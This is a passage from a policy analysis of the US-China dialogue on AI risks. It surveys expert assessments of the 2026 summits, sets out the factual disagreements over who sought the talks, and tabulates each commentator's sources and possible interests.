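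Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that both governments contradict themselves. Washington asks for talks on shared risks while it expands sanctions and treats China's AI as a threat. Beijing asks for substantive technical exchanges, but Xiao concedes that it has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific goals for the dialogue. That leaves the United States to shape much of what the two sides discuss.

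Her concession matters because it comes from inside the Chinese policy community and supports one of the sceptics' main complaints. She also fills part of the gap with her own proposals, which include a list of critical infrastructure that both countries would protect, voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, and a technical working group that meets regularly. She would start with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. A government could carry out most of these ideas in months, so they would be a quick way to test both Beijing's and Washington's intentions.

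Two of her colleagues made similar points in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao, as elsewhere, asked for named contacts and a definition of reportable incidents. Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact in a crisis, but he also said that any talks between the two countries were "a good thing". Many American sceptics would disagree with him, because they think empty talks let Beijing look cooperative without conceding anything.

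### How specialists judged the September summit

Expectations had been low since the May summit, which one Brookings scholar said was about "the optics, not so much the outcomes". The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) found no signed framework in May, only "a signal" that both governments were ready to start talking about limits.

The September summit between Xi and Trump achieved a little more, and observers judged it by what they had hoped for. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the leaders with launching the AI dialogue but noted that technology competition and Taiwan remained unresolved. In the same collection as Jerdén, Shannon Tiezzi, editor-in-chief of The Diplomat, saw few deliverables and considered tariff relief the biggest practical result. Jeffrey Prescott, writing in the same Carnegie series as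 Sheehan, was harsher, accusing Washington, Beijing and the AI industry of choosing ceremony over action.

The panel at Brookings was more hopeful. Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. He and Sheehan said they wanted the November round to produce a structured dialogue that would continue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents across borders. Chan thought both were feasible.

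Neither result was visible by the end of November, and the governments had not confirmed that the round took place. One missed date is weak evidence of bad faith, because diplomatic meetings get delayed and either government could have caused this delay. The two tests are still fair to apply to the next round, because they came from people who support the talks.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

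Observers disagree about who wanted the dialogue. According to McGuire, the Chinese government had long sought one. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* describes it as an American proposal and as Washington's only real leverage at the May summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Beijing announced the dialogue afterwards, but that the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS wrote the piece.

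These accounts can be reconciled. China may well have wanted a dialogue for the status and contact it brings, while the United States supplied most of the content, including the incident channel. Xiao's complaint that Beijing had no public agenda fits this explanation. If so, China's wish to talk does not prove that it has decided what to do about AI risks.

Observers also disagree about the purpose of the failed talks in Geneva. Tech Policy Press describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, while Singer says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks. Because no record of the talks has been published, people can cite them as evidence of Chinese bad faith or simply of poor preparation.

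### Who is judging, and from what sources?

The authors differ in how closely they work with Chinese material and in what they or their employers might gain from being right.

| Author | Use of Chinese sources in the work discussed here | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Refers to military strategists and company statements, but names no documents | Led the Biden-era policy he describes |
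| Sheehan and Singer | Quote no Chinese documents here, but their Carnegie project uses Chinese-language sources and fieldwork | Carnegie helps run the kind of exchanges they recommend |
| Welch | Cites news reports and accounts by AI companies | The German Marshall Fund promotes transatlantic cooperation |
| Channing Lee | Builds her case on Chen's essay and cites official policies | SCSP wants the United States and its allies to win the technology race |
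| Thorbecke | Uses an official summary, company releases and officials' remarks | No obvious stake, though columnists need a clear thesis |
| Jerdén | Cites statements by Chinese ministries | Concerned with what a US–China deal means for Europe |
| Xiao | Draws on Xi's speech and on Chinese policy circles | Her centre would gain from more exchanges |

Chan has an interest similar to Xiao's. Brookings and her centre at Tsinghua have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). People who have spent years in such meetings know the other side's experts well, but they also have an incentive to believe that the meetings work.

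Institutions that stress competition have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists SCSP and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view of a race with China. *Channing Lee*, a profile by the American United Nations association UNA-NCA, describes SCSP's task as advising on how to win the "techno-economic competition". These interests are not a fair reason to dismiss Lee's own article, since she documents her claims and gives Chinese safety researchers credit.

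Analysts who read Chinese sources draw different conclusions. Channing Lee and China Media Project use them to show how much Beijing cares about political control and prestige, while the Carnegie researchers see growing concern about extreme risks. These findings are compatible, because Chinese officials can hold all of these concerns at once. McGuire's prediction about what Beijing would do under greater pressure is harder to check, even with Chinese sources, because officials are unlikely to say publicly what they would do.
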